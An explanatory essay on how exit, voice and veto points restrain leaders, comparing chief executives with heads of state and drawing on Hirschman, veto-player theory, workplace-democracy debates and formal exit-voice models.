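# When Leaders May Rule Without Vetoes: Exit, Voice and One-Person Rule in Companies and States

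## What are exit, voice and veto points?

Exit, voice and veto points are terms from economics and political science for ways people can restrain or escape whoever holds power over them. Exit means leaving an organisation or a state, or withdrawing one's labour, custom or capital from it. Voice means trying to change it from within, by complaint, protest, bargaining or vote. A veto point is a stage in a decision at which someone can stop a proposal. Most people accept that a company's chief executive can decide alone, but reject the same power in a head of state. A common explanation is that people can leave a company but can hardly leave their country, so citizens need votes and vetoes instead.

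### One decision in two settings

Suppose the chief executive of a large manufacturer decides one evening to close the division that makes hospital beds, and the factory stops work by morning. No employee, customer or shareholder can stop the closure that night, but they can respond to it. An engineer who lost her job can complain, go to her union if she has one, or sue over her severance pay while she looks for other work. Her colleagues in other divisions can resign if they dislike what they have seen. A hospital that bought the beds can order from a competitor. A shareholder who thinks the closure was a mistake can sell her shares, or keep them and vote against the directors at the next annual meeting.

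Now suppose that on the same evening the country's president signs an order closing every public hospital in one region. A patient who needs dialysis can travel to the next region or, in principle, emigrate. She can also write to her representative, march, and vote against the president at the next election. A nurse can resign from the health service but remains a citizen and a taxpayer. The owner of a local business can move money abroad, and the health minister can quit. The constitution determines whether anybody can stop the order. Parliament may have to approve it, a court may be able to suspend it, or the president may be free to act alone.

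The company's hold on the engineer ended with her job. The president's hold on the patient did not end with the hospital.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert O. Hirschman introduced the terms exit and voice in a 1970 book about how people respond when a firm, an organisation or a state gets worse. Exit means leaving, as when a customer changes brands, a member resigns or a citizen emigrates. Voice is a broader category that ranges from grumbling to violent protest, and it includes both a petition that the president can ignore and a vote that removes the president from office. Hirschman wanted to know how either response might push a failing organisation to recover. He also considered loyalty, an attachment to the organisation that makes people slower to leave and more willing to try voice first. People can combine exit and voice, as when a shareholder sells half their shares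 and complains as the owner of the rest.

Shareholders were one of Hirschman's own cases. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, a set of second thoughts on his book of the same title, Hirschman (1974) recalled the Wall Street rule that investors who dislike a company's management should sell their stock. Large private universities in the United States had begun to depart from that rule around 1970, when campaigners pressed them over corporate conduct on matters such as pollution and racial discrimination. The universities generally kept their shares and used their influence on management. Hirschman concluded more broadly that customers drift away if a firm's food starts to taste worse, but people protest if it endangers health. By that reasoning, a hospital closure should prompt voice even among residents who could easily get treatment elsewhere.

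Voice usually takes time and effort, and sometimes money. People can also free ride, since everyone in the region gains if the hospitals reopen, including those who stayed at home during the march. But Hirschman came to think that the effort can become a benefit, because people sometimes want to take part for its own sake. The protests that followed the American invasion of Cambodia and the shooting of students at Kent State University in 1970 suggested this to him.

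### Exit cost

Exit cost is everything a person loses by leaving, including income, savings, friends, language and legal status. In his book, Hirschman mostly treated exit as costless unless loyalty stood in the way, but in 1974 he conceded that he had taken this too much for granted. His correction concerned firms that buy a specialised part from one of a few suppliers. Such a firm may have spent considerable time and money teaching its supplier what it needs, and would have to do so again with a new one, even if it felt no loyalty to the old one. An engineer who has spent ten years learning one company's machines faces a similar loss on leaving.

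Two people who stay may look alike from outside, even though one is attached to the place and the other cannot afford to leave. The losses from leaving also vary widely within one organisation. An unmarried programmer of 25 and a machinist of 58 with a mortgage may have identical contracts and the same legal right to resign, but face very different losses if they do.

Leaving may not help even when the exit cost is low, because that cost includes only what a person gives up to leave, not how good the alternatives are. The patient may be able to reach the next region for the price of a bus ticket and find its hospitals closed too.

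### Who is leaving?

The groups who can leave a company or a state differ in what they withdraw and what they give up by leaving, so the phrase "people can leave" is too vague to support much of an argument.

| Who leaves | What they withdraw | What they may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Employees of a company | Labour and know-how | Wages, seniority, colleagues, sometimes a work visa |
| Customers of a company | Custom | Time and money spent on switching |
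| Investors in a company | Capital | The gap between what they paid and what a buyer will give |
| Residents of a state | Their presence, work and taxes | Home, job, friends, everyday use of their language, legal status |
| Owners of capital in a state | Investment | Taxes and fees on moving it, and whatever cannot move, such as land |
| Officials of a state | Service and expertise | Salary, position, influence over policy |

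Some of these exits are only partial. An investor who sells shares on the stock market passes them to another investor, and the company keeps the money it originally raised, though its share price falls if enough holders sell. Capital can leave a country while its owner stays. An official can leave the government and go on living under it, as the nurse and the health minister do in the example. One person often belongs to several groups. The engineer may own shares in the company that has just dismissed her. She can sell them in a minute, but finding a new job may take her months, and getting a new nationality many years.

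### Veto points and veto players

Anyone can complain, and anyone with somewhere to go can leave. A veto is different, because it comes with a position in a procedure.

In *Institutions, Veto Points, and Policy Results*, the political scientist Ellen Immergut (1990) used the history of health insurance to show how opponents block political decisions. A proposal needs agreement at several points, in different arenas, and a veto point is one at which opponents can stop it. Politicians in Sweden, France and Switzerland had proposed similar reforms, and elite private doctors objected in all three countries. The Swedish government had secure majorities in both houses of parliament, so once the cabinet had decided, nobody was likely to overturn the decision at a later stage. French governments of the Fourth Republic (1946–1958) had no stable majority, so doctors with friends among the deputies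 could get a bill changed or stopped in parliament. Swiss opponents could also force a referendum after parliament had voted. Immergut concluded that there are "veto points within political systems and not veto groups within societies", meaning that the doctors' power to block reform depended on where the procedure gave them an opportunity to do so.

A veto player is an actor rather than a place in the decision process. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) defines veto players as the individual or collective decision-makers who must agree before the status quo can change. In Greece, parliament must vote for a change to the law. In the United States, the House, the Senate and the president must all agree, unless two thirds of each chamber override the president. *Veto Players* (Tsebelis 2002) builds a general theory of policy change on this definition and distinguishes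 institutional veto players, whom the constitution names, from partisan ones, such as the parties in a coalition government.

Veto points are closely related to veto players. Immergut (2010), in *Political Institutions*, treats veto points as another way of looking at institutional veto players, and adds that opponents of a law use veto points to block it, since the points veto nothing by themselves. Suppose the president's hospital order needs the consent of a senate. The senate vote is the veto point, and the senate, acting through its majority, is the veto player. If the president's own party holds that majority and votes as the president wishes, the constitution still requires the vote, but the order will pass unchanged. Immergut would call this vote a potential veto point, which becomes relevant when the senate majority differs from the government's.

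The number of vetoes a leader faces therefore depends on whether one counts only the positions that carry a veto or also considers what the people in them want. Jahn (2013), in *The Veto Player Approach in Macro-Comparative Politics*, uses this distinction to separate two traditions of research. In his example, five actors each hold a veto over social spending, and they want it to be 31, 32, 33, 34 and 35 per cent of national output. A count of veto points gives five, while a veto player analysis uses only the distance between 31 and 35, because if the two outermost actors agree on a change, the three between them will not block it.

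The same logic implies that a US president whose party controls both chambers faces no separate veto player, and Immergut's 2010 chapter presents the case that way. Tsebelis instead counts three veto players in every year, because American parties are not the disciplined blocs that this conclusion requires. He says the three players' positions are closer in some years than in others.

Deciding who has a veto can be hard, for example when a court or a faction inside a governing party might count as a veto player. Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, groups both approaches under one label and lists this as the first problem they share. A researcher who is free to split and merge actors after the fact can find a veto player behind almost any outcome. Who has a veto can also depend on the route a proposal takes. Tsebelis describes how the French president François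 Mitterrand, facing a hostile parliamentary majority, refused to sign its government's ordinances. The majority then passed the same measures as ordinary laws, which Mitterrand could not veto. Some oppositions are also unable to use a veto point that exists on paper. Popic (2021) compares health reforms in Slovakia and Hungary in *Veto Points Revisited* and argues that an opposition's ability to block a government through veto points depends on how stable the parties' relations are with one another and with their voters.

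A veto can only protect the status quo. The senate can refuse to let the hospitals close, but it cannot use its veto to make the president build a new one. This is why the word "overnight" in the example matters. If the order takes effect at once and only a new law can reverse it, closed hospitals are the status quo by morning. Those who want them open then need the agreement of every veto holder, and a president who can veto legislation can refuse.

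### Insulated leadership

Insulated leadership is leadership that the people subject to it can neither remove nor block. People who argue about it often treat three separate conditions as one: no one can block the leader's decisions, no one can remove the leader, and no one outside the leader's control can appoint the successor.

A typical chief executive is insulated from vetoes but not from removal. Nobody at the bed factory could stop the closure, but the board of directors can dismiss the chief executive for it and choose the successor. Even the insulation from vetoes is limited, since some decisions, such as a merger, commonly need the approval of the board or the shareholders. A hereditary monarch in a parliamentary state keeps the throne for life but cannot close a hospital. A president for life who rules by decree is insulated from both vetoes and removal, but may still lack the third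 kind of insulation, control over the succession, if an independent assembly will elect the next president rather than the president naming an heir.

It also matters whom the leader is insulated from. The board can remove the chief executive, but the engineer has no formal part in that decision unless she sits on the board or holds shares. The president who closes hospitals by decree and faces an election in two years can, like the chief executive, act at once and lose the post later, but the patient is one of the voters who can remove the president.

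In politics, a "benevolent dictator" is a ruler without effective checks who is believed to govern for the good of the ruled. Programmers use the phrase half-jokingly for the founder of an open-source software project who has the last word in disputes among its contributors. Guido van Rossum, the creator of the programming language Python, long held the title "benevolent dictator for life". Anyone who dislikes such a founder's decisions may copy the code and start a rival version.

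## Why is one-person rule accepted in companies and rejected in states?

The common answer, that people can leave a company but can hardly leave a country, is an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Unchecked power over people is tolerable if they can leave at low cost.
2. People can leave companies at low cost.
3. People cannot leave states at low cost.
4. So states need votes and vetoes, and companies do not.

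As it stands, the argument supports only half of its conclusion. If easy exit makes unchecked power tolerable, companies may do without checks. It doesn't follow that states need them, because something else, such as a ruler who governs well, might make a state's unchecked power tolerable. To show that states need checks, a defender has to claim that unchecked power is tolerable *only* if people can leave easily. Even then, someone could accept every premise and conclude that states should become easier to leave, which is roughly what the blogger Curtis Yarvin once proposed.

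### Who defends the exit argument?

The philosopher Richard Arneson defends the premise that easy exit excuses unchecked power. *Robert Dahl and the Right to Workplace Democracy* (Mayer, 2001) reports his view that having options and having democratic rights "may be substitutes for one another". On his view, an employee who could work elsewhere but stays has accepted her lack of a vote, so nobody wrongs her by withholding one. Citizens usually cannot avoid the consequences of their government's decisions, and the vote is there to keep those consequences tolerable. Arneson accepts that, by the same reasoning, workers in an isolated company town would have a claim to share power in the company. He also accepts that an autocracy's subjects would have a much weaker claim to a vote if they could move easily to and from a neighbouring democracy that shared their culture.

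In 1972, the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz supported the premise about companies with a stronger claim than the argument requires, that a firm has "no power of fiat" (quoted in González-Ricoy, *Little Republics*, 2021). They compared telling an employee to type a letter with telling a grocer which brand of tuna to sell you. In both cases, they argued, either side can end the dealings at any time, so the employee can "fire" the employer as readily as the employer can fire her. If they were right, a company would contain no authority for votes or vetoes to check.

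Jan Narveson, a libertarian philosopher, supports the contrast between the second and third premises by arguing that work is voluntary in a way that subjection to a state is not. Apart from the question of leaving, he argues that a state, unlike a company, can send men with guns to enforce its orders, and that owners' moral right to their property overrides any right employees may have to a say in running the business.

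### Does cheap exit excuse unchecked power?

The engineer in the bed factory could have resigned at any time before the closure. But she could not have dismissed the chief executive and kept her own job, while the chief executive could have dismissed her and stayed. González-Ricoy makes this reply to Alchian and Demsetz, and it seems decisive against the claim that the two sides hold equal power. The economist Oliver Hart pointed out another problem with the grocer comparison, which is that a grocer with a thousand customers can do without one of them, but most employees have only one job.

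According to an older economic theory, authority is the reason companies exist. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that people could in principle produce everything by trading as independent contractors, but they would have to renegotiate whenever conditions changed. It is cheaper to hire employees and let a manager reassign them when a machine breaks down or a colleague is ill. In Coase's example, a workman moves from one department to another because he is ordered to. On this theory, people accept managerial power because it is useful, whether or not they could easily leave.

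González-Ricoy agrees that people usually lose more by emigrating than by changing jobs, though he thinks people exaggerate the difference. How much employees lose by leaving is an empirical question, but one of his arguments does not depend on the answer. The actor Gérard Depardieu quickly obtained Russian citizenship in 2013 and could leave France with almost no loss, yet nobody concluded that France no longer needed checks on its government. By the same reasoning, the fact that a few engineers or doctors have many job offers does not remove the case for checks on the managers of everyone else.

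His main objection would hold even if people lost almost nothing by leaving a job. He compares two equally ruthless dictatorships, one with an open border and one with guards who stop people fleeing. He argues that the open border makes the first somewhat less bad but hardly weakens the case for checking its dictator's power. This example is not conclusive, because we may be reacting to the ruthlessness rather than the missing vote. His other example avoids that problem. People can move between towns far more easily than between countries, yet few of us would let a mayor rule without checks. Mayer adds that many Americans could leave their municipality more easily than their job. If Arneson is right, most of them have no moral right to vote in local elections.

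González-Ricoy argues that a town's authority over its residents is continuous and affects their basic interests. A boxing match is soon over, so free entry and exit may be all it requires. A job is more like living in a town than like a boxing match.

Mayer draws a different lesson from the towns. He thinks the exit argument is wrong to focus on whether people can leave, and that what matters is whether they could have refused to come under the power in the first place, which he calls a "subjection option". A novice who enters a monastery knows that the superior will rule and could have stayed out, so denying the novice a vote is no injustice. Residents of a town or a country never had that choice, because the government applies its rules to everyone in the territory. Since employees did have it, Mayer can concede that leaving a job may be as hard as leaving a town, and perhaps even a country,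 and still deny that employees have a right to elect their managers.

An obvious objection is that most people have to work for somebody, so being free to refuse a particular job means little. Mayer takes this seriously, but thinks the proper remedy is to give them better options through a generous welfare state or a redistribution of property. The law might also set a minimum of protection or voice that no employee can bargain away, just as it sets a minimum wage. But he compares guaranteeing every worker an equal vote to guaranteeing every worker the same pay as the chief executive.

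Mayer's test works better than Arneson's for towns and monasteries, but immigrants are a difficult case for it. A person who moves abroad for work chooses to come under new laws, much as a recruit chooses to come under new managers. Mayer wants immigrants to have an equal vote after a reasonable period of residence, so he has to say that they merely enter a jurisdiction, whereas the recruit joins an association. If that distinction holds, the exit argument needs a new first premise, about freedom to stay out, and the difficulty of leaving becomes much less important.

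### Force, scope and final authority

Even if exit doesn't explain the difference, other features of states might. González-Ricoy examines three common candidates.

Only the state may lawfully use physical force against people who disobey it, or authorise others to do so, whereas a manager can at worst dismiss a disobedient employee. González-Ricoy replies first that the threat of dismissal can also be coercive. Even Robert Nozick, a philosopher who defended private enterprise, used this threat as an example of coercion. For a medieval Christian, excommunication could be worse than a beating, and for some employees losing a job is worse than a fine.

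González-Ricoy's second reply is a stronger objection to the argument from force. Governments do many things that involve no force, such as issuing a public apology or deciding how to use state property, and we expect democratic control over those too. The president's hospital order sends nobody to prison, but the dialysis patient would still consider it her business. A defender of the argument from force could answer that the state built the hospitals with taxes, which people pay under threat of force. But González-Ricoy also imagines a state whose laws are wholly just and whose citizens all obey willingly. Its decisions would still shape their lives every day, and he thinks they would still be entitled to control those decisions. He concludes that force is sufficient to justify checks on power but not necessary, though he grants that power backed by force calls for stricter checks.

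States also rule over more of life. A chief executive cannot tax people, outlaw a religion or ban same-sex marriage. González-Ricoy concedes this but argues that an employer's power goes further than a liberal state's in some ways. Employment contracts leave most instructions unspecified, since nobody can list in advance everything a job may require. Unless law or a collective agreement prevents it, managers can change a schedule without notice or appeal, monitor phone calls, and forbid a crucifix or a political badge at work. They can also set people's goals. A law firm assigns its lawyers the clients they will defend, whereas a liberal state is supposed to let citizens pursue their own ends. So states have more extreme powers, but employers may control what people do each day in more detail. This supports different controls for each, perhaps lighter ones for companies, but is no reason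 to exempt companies altogether.

The last proposed difference is that a sovereign state has final authority, so nobody can appeal beyond it, whereas an employee can take an unlawful order to court. Employees in a democracy also help elect the legislators who write company law, so as citizens they already have some control over managers. González-Ricoy replies that if a majority voted to install an all-powerful president for life, the vote might make the office legitimate but would not make it democratic or unobjectionable. He also returns to the example of towns, which still hold elections even though they are subject to national law.

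These replies refute only part of the argument. A court above the company protects employees from theft, assault and breach of contract, but it cannot review every lawful choice a manager makes. A judge may award the engineer her severance pay, but will not reopen the factory just because closing it was unwise.

### Who keeps the ruler within the law?

Scott Alexander's *Moldbug Sold Out* (2025) gives a different account of final authority, which starts from the ruler's own obedience to the law. It replies to Yarvin, who wrote his early political essays under the name Mencius Moldbug. Yarvin often argues that companies such as Apple are in effect monarchies, that they make excellent laptops, and that a randomly chosen chief executive of a large American company would run Washington better than its present government. Alexander grants for the sake of argument that companies are better governed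 than democracies, but he thinks the comparison fails because the two have different problems to solve.

A company starts within an existing legal system, where a power greater than the company will enforce its bylaws, so the people who design its governance need only ask how to get competent management. The founders of a state have to create the rule of law from nothing and protect it without help from a greater power.

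Alexander illustrates this with two thefts. If Apple's chief executive kept the profits for himself instead of paying investors their dividends, the United States government would stop him. Now suppose the president had the country's five richest billionaires murdered and took their property. The police ought to intervene, but the police chief ultimately answers to the president, so states divide power among several bodies. The president might then order the army to arrest the members of those bodies. The only protection is to divide power further and to have some loyalty to the constitution among the people who would carry out the order. Alexander thinks companies manage without a separation of powers because "they never encounter the problem that separation of powers was intended to solve".

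This argument holds however easy or hard it is to leave. If moving between countries were as simple as changing jobs, a president above the law could still rob people before they left, or close the border on the day they tried. If leaving a company became ruinously expensive, as in Arneson's isolated town, its chief executive would have more power over the workers, but the police could still arrest him for stealing their savings. Somebody also has to enforce the freedom to leave. The courts will make the company pay the engineer's last wages when she resigns, but a citizen who wants to leave with her savings needs a government that obeys its own laws.

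The argument is better at explaining why companies can work well without internal vetoes than why employees should have no say. It shows that somebody must be able to stop a lawless ruler, but a court or a hereditary senate could do that without giving ordinary people a vote. It also barely covers harmful but legal decisions, such as the closure of the bed factory.

Alexander acknowledges that companies are not always well governed internally. Some successful technology firms have boards that mostly approve whatever the chief executive wants. Investors watch less closely because the executive has been right so often, and they sometimes regret it. But even a chief executive who controls the board is still subject to the state.

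Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, described a similar arrangement in an August 2025 interview on the podcast Bankless. Buterin opposes dictatorship but thinks it has a real advantage, which is that a dictator can direct large projects without negotiating with everyone. He suggested that democratic capitalism gains this advantage by "putting dictators in a box", with entrepreneurs as the dictators. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, can command enormous resources with little need for anyone's agreement, but a more democratic layer of society sets the rules and incentives he faces. If he makes the world better, he earns more and can attempt something bigger. He earns less for making it worse, and in the extreme case goes to jail.

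The image adds a condition to Alexander's argument, since Buterin warned that the arrangement breaks down if entrepreneurs escape the box and start writing their own incentives. A company that can dictate the law to its own government no longer has an independent power above it. González-Ricoy recalls that early corporations such as the English East India Company could themselves pass regulations, imprison people and wage war. The chief executive of such a company is closer to Alexander's president than to the head of Apple.

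Buterin also applied the idea to Ethereum, where faster and more centralised networks run on top of a shared base network. A user censored by the operator of one of these networks can force a transaction through the base network and withdraw their assets. But he noted that this protection is a sham if the base network lacks room for everybody to exit at once. Here too, the option to leave depends on a system that the operator does not control.

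### Should companies be governed like states?

The political theorist Robert Dahl did not accept these reasons for treating companies differently. In *A Preface to Economic Democracy* (1985), he argued that if democracy is justified in the state, it must also be justified in economic enterprises. Philosophers call this the parallel-case argument. It is the best-known use of the firm-state analogy, the claim that managers' power over employees is similar enough to a state's power over citizens to call for similar controls.

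Dahl set out seven assumptions that together give the members of any association a right to govern it democratically. In Mayer's summary, they are that:

- the association makes decisions that bind all its members;
- it deliberates before adopting rules;
- only people subject to binding decisions ought to make them;
- each person's good deserves equal consideration;
- each adult is the final judge of his or her own interests;
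- the adult members are roughly equally qualified to decide which matters need a binding collective decision;
- people with equally valid claims to something divisible, such as votes, should get equal shares.

Dahl thought critics could seriously dispute only two of these in a company: that its decisions are binding, and that employees are qualified to govern. He replied that a severe sanction such as dismissal is enough to make a decision binding, even without police. He also argued that employees usually know more about their company than citizens know about public affairs, so anyone who thinks employees are unfit to govern should think the same of voters. Employees also have good reason to care about the company's future, since they can't change jobs as easily as an investor can sell shares.

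That left the owners' rights. Dahl denied that owning a company is a moral right strong enough to override self-government, and Narveson insisted that it is. The philosopher Christopher McMahon avoids the dispute by arguing that ownership lets you veto any use of your property that someone else proposes, but does not entitle you to command people. An owner may lock workers out of the factory, but needs some further justification for telling them what to do inside it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Economic Democracy* adds that shareholders do not own a modern corporation in the way a family owns its shop, because the corporation is a legal person in which shareholders have only certain rights.

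González-Ricoy (2014), in *Firms, States, and Democracy*, shows how the parallel-case argument works against familiar objections to workplace democracy. If only those who supply the capital should govern a company, then perhaps only those who pay the taxes should govern a country. The American founder John Jay liked to say that those who own the country ought to govern it. Few people would now agree with him, so anyone who wants to exclude employees from governing companies needs another reason. González-Ricoy recognises that the parallel-case argument succeeds only if the features that justify democracy in states also exist in companies and no difference between the two cancels the justification. He therefore treats it as a real reason for workplace democracy but not a decisive one.

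The political theorists Hélène Landemore and Isabelle Ferreras answered six objections of this kind in what González-Ricoy calls the most complete study of the analogy. The objections are that companies and states have different ends, that shareholders have property rights, that workers consent to their position, that workers can leave, that they may lack the expertise to govern, and that companies are fragile. Landemore and Ferreras found all six unconvincing, but they did not claim to have settled the case for workplace democracy.

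Fragility may be the most troublesome of the six, because it gives companies a practical reason to avoid shared control. A company that takes months to agree on a new product may go bankrupt before it decides. Economists make a related efficiency argument that checks on managers bring back the bargaining costs that companies exist to avoid. González-Ricoy replies that this may justify giving managers open-ended authority, but does not justify making them unaccountable to the people they command. Employees could elect a chief executive who then makes daily decisions alone. The need for speed is therefore a much weaker reason to reject votes than to reject vetoes. The exit argument, on which companies need neither, does not account for this difference.

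In *Democratizing the Corporation*, Ferreras nonetheless proposes a veto for workers, whom she calls "labor investors". Companies would have two chambers, one for those who invest capital and one for those who invest labour, and major decisions would need a majority in each. In lecture slides, Ferreras (2022) places this proposal in a history of democratisation in which a dominant group accepts, or is forced to accept, a veto by representatives of people it used to exclude. Gridlock is a familiar problem in politics, and *Workplace Democracy, the Bicameral Firm, and Stakeholder Theory* identifies a risk of it between the two sides of the company.

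The philosopher Roberto Frega thinks that people who want democracy at work should stop arguing from an analogy between companies and states. He considers the analogy inherently inconclusive, and a category mistake because it treats companies and states as the same kind of thing. He also thinks it distracts from the central question of what democratising a workplace would involve in practice and what it would take. His first objection has some force, because each side can always find another similarity or difference. But the analogy is still useful for testing reasons. If someone says that employees need no vote because they can leave, it is fair to ask whether they would say the same about the residents of a town.

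### Which premises are empirical?

Researchers can test the premises about how hard it is to leave companies and states, and the answers may differ between a surgeon and a cleaner, or between a rich emigrant and a refugee. The premise that easy exit makes unchecked power tolerable is a moral claim, so data on job changes can't establish it. But one common reason for believing it is the factual claim that leaders treat people better when those people might otherwise leave. Alexander's argument also depends on a factual premise, that the state is strong and independent enough to enforce the law against the company. Dahl's case depends partly on whether employees are competent to govern the companies they work for, which is also a factual question.

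## How does the option to leave restrain a leader?

In his 1970 book, Hirschman described how departures can prompt an organisation to fix its problems. Suppose a manufacturer's hospital beds start to break. The hospitals that inspect their equipment most carefully notice first and buy their next beds elsewhere. The drop in sales makes the managers look for the cause, and they fix the beds before the other customers leave. No hospital has to complain, or even care whether the manufacturer recovers.

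Customers' departures restrain managers only if sales fall. If three manufacturers all sell hospital beds that break, each may gain about as many angry customers from its rivals as it loses to them, so its sales stay level. Enough customers must also stay, because fixing the beds takes time and money. If every hospital switched in the first week, the company might go bankrupt before its engineers found the fault. Hirschman thought a firm did best with a mixture of alert customers, whose departure warns the managers, and inert ones, who keep paying while the managers respond.

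But when alert customers leave, a business often loses the people who would have complained most effectively. Hirschman used this to explain why Nigeria's railways performed so badly despite competition from trucks. According to The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman*, he argued that businesses with cargo to ship, potentially the railways' most vocal customers, had quickly moved to trucks. The government owned and subsidised the railways, so their managers felt little pressure from the lost revenue.

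Hirschman thought state schools might suffer in the same way if the parents who cared most about education moved their children to private ones. The departures might prompt the schools to act, but they would lose the parents most likely to press for improvements. Schoppa notes in *Taking Voice Seriously* that officials might even welcome the reduced pressure.

### When does a leader give way?

Hirschman treated decline as an accident that managers would want to correct once they knew about it. But a president who closes hospitals on purpose already knows they have closed, so patients who leave can change the president's mind only if the president loses something when they go.

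Clark, Golder and Golder model this situation as a game in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (2017). A government has taken something worth 1 from a citizen. She can leave, protest, or stay and say nothing, which they call loyalty. If she protests, the government either gives back what it took or ignores her. If it ignores her, she can still leave.

Three quantities determine the outcome. E is what leaving is worth to her, with staying and bearing the loss set at 0. It depends on what she would lose by leaving and how good her alternatives are. The quantity c is what she loses by protesting. L is what her loyalty is worth to the government, perhaps because she votes for it or invests in the economy.

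| What happens | Citizen's payoff | Government's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves at once | E | 1 |
| She stays and says nothing | 0 | 1 + L |
| She protests and the government gives way | 1 − c | L |
| She protests, the government ignores her, and she leaves | E − c | 1 |
| She protests, the government ignores her, and she stays | −c | 1 + L |

Solving the game means working backward from the citizen's last choice. If the government ignores her, she leaves only if E is greater than 0, in which case she has what Clark and colleagues call a credible exit threat. Without that threat, the government can ignore her and keep both her loyalty and what it took. If she would leave, the government gets 1 by ignoring her and L by giving way, so it gives way only if L is greater than 1.

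Suppose a surgeon wants the president to reopen a hospital, and protesting would lower her payoff by 0.2. She has a good job offer abroad, so leaving would give her a payoff of 0.5 (her E). The government values her loyalty at 1.5. It would get 1 by ignoring her and 1.5 by giving way, so it gives way. She ends up with 0.8, which is more than she would get by leaving.

Her colleague is just as valuable to the government, but he cares for a sick parent and would lose by emigrating, so his E is −0.5. The government would get 2.5 by ignoring him and only 1.5 by reopening the hospital. He knows this, so he says nothing and gets 0. A retired patient could move in with her daughter abroad, which gives her the same E as the surgeon, but the government values her loyalty at only 0.5. It would rather lose her than reopen the hospital, so she leaves without protesting.

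A better job offer can lead even the surgeon to leave without protesting, although the government would have given way if she had. If leaving were worth 0.9 to her, she would go at once, because a successful protest would bring her only 0.8. Clark and colleagues apply this reasoning to wealthy parents who choose a private school when they could have forced a state school to improve, which is close to Hirschman's own worry.

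In Clark and colleagues' model, a government that can choose at the start whether to take anything leaves people like the surgeon alone. The most powerful people may therefore rarely need to speak up. Clark and colleagues give the example of Sweden's Wallenberg family, which reportedly controlled 40 per cent of the country's stock market in the late 1990s and has a Latin motto meaning "to be, not to be seen". The silence of ordinary citizens is just as hard to interpret, because a government may depend heavily on them and still ignore them if they cannot leave. Clark and colleagues think East Germany's government did this before 1989.

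In this version of the game, everyone knows everyone else's payoffs, and nobody protests. Clark and colleagues attribute much real protest to mistakes, as when people think the government needs them more than it does. But uncertainty can also help those who cannot leave. If the government can't tell the surgeon from her colleague, and thinks it likely enough that either would go, it may give way to both, so the colleague is better off if the government doesn't know about his sick parent.

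Clark and colleagues conclude that voice has power only when the person using it could leave and the government would mind. They define exit broadly, to include working less and moving savings. It also includes voting against the government, which most people would call voice. So the game does not show that a vote is useless to the colleague. If enough people like him can vote the government out, they have an exit threat in this sense without emigrating. Complaints fail when there is no sanction behind them, at least against a leader who knows what the complainers can do.

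### Silencing people or closing the border

A leader may be able to make it harder for people to protest or leave. *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* (Gehlbach 2006) examines when a leader gains by doing so. In the model, a leader and a group of citizens divide something worth 1. If the citizens leave, the two sides together get less than 1, so there is always a division that both prefer to the citizens leaving.

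Voice here means organising to bargain with the leader, which has a cost. The leader makes unorganised citizens a take-it-or-leave-it offer worth only what they would get by leaving. Organised citizens get that amount plus half of what the two sides together gain if the citizens stay. The two sides share a total of 1 if the citizens stay; if they leave, the citizens get q<sub>C</sub> and the leader gets q<sub>L</sub>. Organising is therefore worthwhile when it costs less than (1 − q<sub>C</sub> − q<sub>L</sub>)/2.

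Suppose each side would get 0.2 if the citizens left. Unorganised citizens get 0.2 and the leader keeps 0.8. If the citizens organise, each side gets 0.5, so they will organise if the burden of doing so is less than 0.3. If the burden is 0.25, the leader might ban meetings and arrest a few speakers, raising it to 0.35. The citizens then give up, and the leader gets 0.8 instead of 0.5. In Gehlbach's model, leaders always have this incentive to suppress voice, though suppression also has a downside.

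Closing the border is riskier. With the border open and the cost of organising at 0.35, the citizens stay silent and the leader gets 0.8. Closing the border makes leaving worth nothing to the citizens. If they remained silent, the leader could keep the whole 1. But organising would now bring them 0.4 instead of nothing, which is more than it costs, so they organise and the leader's share falls to 0.6. If organising had cost 0.5, they would have stayed silent and lost everything. A leader therefore gains from closing the border when the cost of organising has already been raised enough to keep the citizens silent.

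A leader can also gain by opening the border. Suppose organising again takes 0.25 from what the citizens get, and the leader makes leaving easier, which raises its value to them from 0.2 to 0.4. Organising is no longer worthwhile for them, and the leader's share rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The citizens gain too, because they now get 0.4 without organising, whereas before they got 0.5 but kept only 0.25 after organising. Gehlbach observes that dictators often let people emigrate while cracking down on dissent at home. In practice a leader cannot know exactly how hard people will find it to organise, so in Gehlbach's model the leader weighs the probability that they will.

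Loyalty can have the same effect as a partly closed border. Someone who would be miserable anywhere else has a lower q<sub>C</sub>, so the leader can treat that person worse. This kind of loyalty, which Gehlbach calls an "exit tax", may push people into organising, but it does not make them better off. Loyalty felt as a duty to fight for one's rights makes organising less of a burden, and Gehlbach finds that it can leave people better off.

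### Does voice need a way out?

Schoppa objects that formal models like these neglect the power of people who have nowhere to go. In both models, people have already overcome free riding, or do so whenever it would benefit them. Schoppa thinks being trapped helps people overcome it, and gives an example from the political scientist Luis Medina in which a dictator considers charging five times as much for water. Nobody can stop drinking water or buy it more cheaply elsewhere, so the increase would hurt everyone at once. Once a few people start to organise, others see that the effort might succeed and join in. Organising is also easier for people who have lived beside one another for years than for people who come and go.

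The dictator may not know how much people will bear. A cautious one might double the price, then triple it, and retreat at the first signs of organised resistance. On this account, voice gives the leader information well before anyone is strong enough to bring the government down. Clark and colleagues leave this out of their main game by assuming the government already knows what everyone will do.

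In the example above, the citizens behind the closed border still got 0.4 by bargaining, because the leader also stood to lose if the talks failed. So it seems unfair of Schoppa to treat Gehlbach's model as another in which voice has no power without exit.

Schoppa concludes that leaders respond best when people can leave very easily or cannot leave at all. In between, leaving is easy enough to discourage people from organising but too hard for most of them to actually leave. A family with one other school within reach may be in this position. Schoppa supports this conclusion with reasoning and examples, not measurements, and calls for experiments and observational studies. If the conclusion is right, making a company or a state slightly easier to leave could weaken the restraint on its leader.

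### Do a few movers protect everyone else?

The option to leave can restrain a leader even if some people would never use it. The economist James Buchanan wanted regional governments to compete for residents within a federation whose central government guaranteed their freedom to move. *Federalism and Individual Sovereignty* (Buchanan 1996) argues that this would make even citizens who would never consider moving safer, because a few of their neighbours might leave if the regional government treated them badly.

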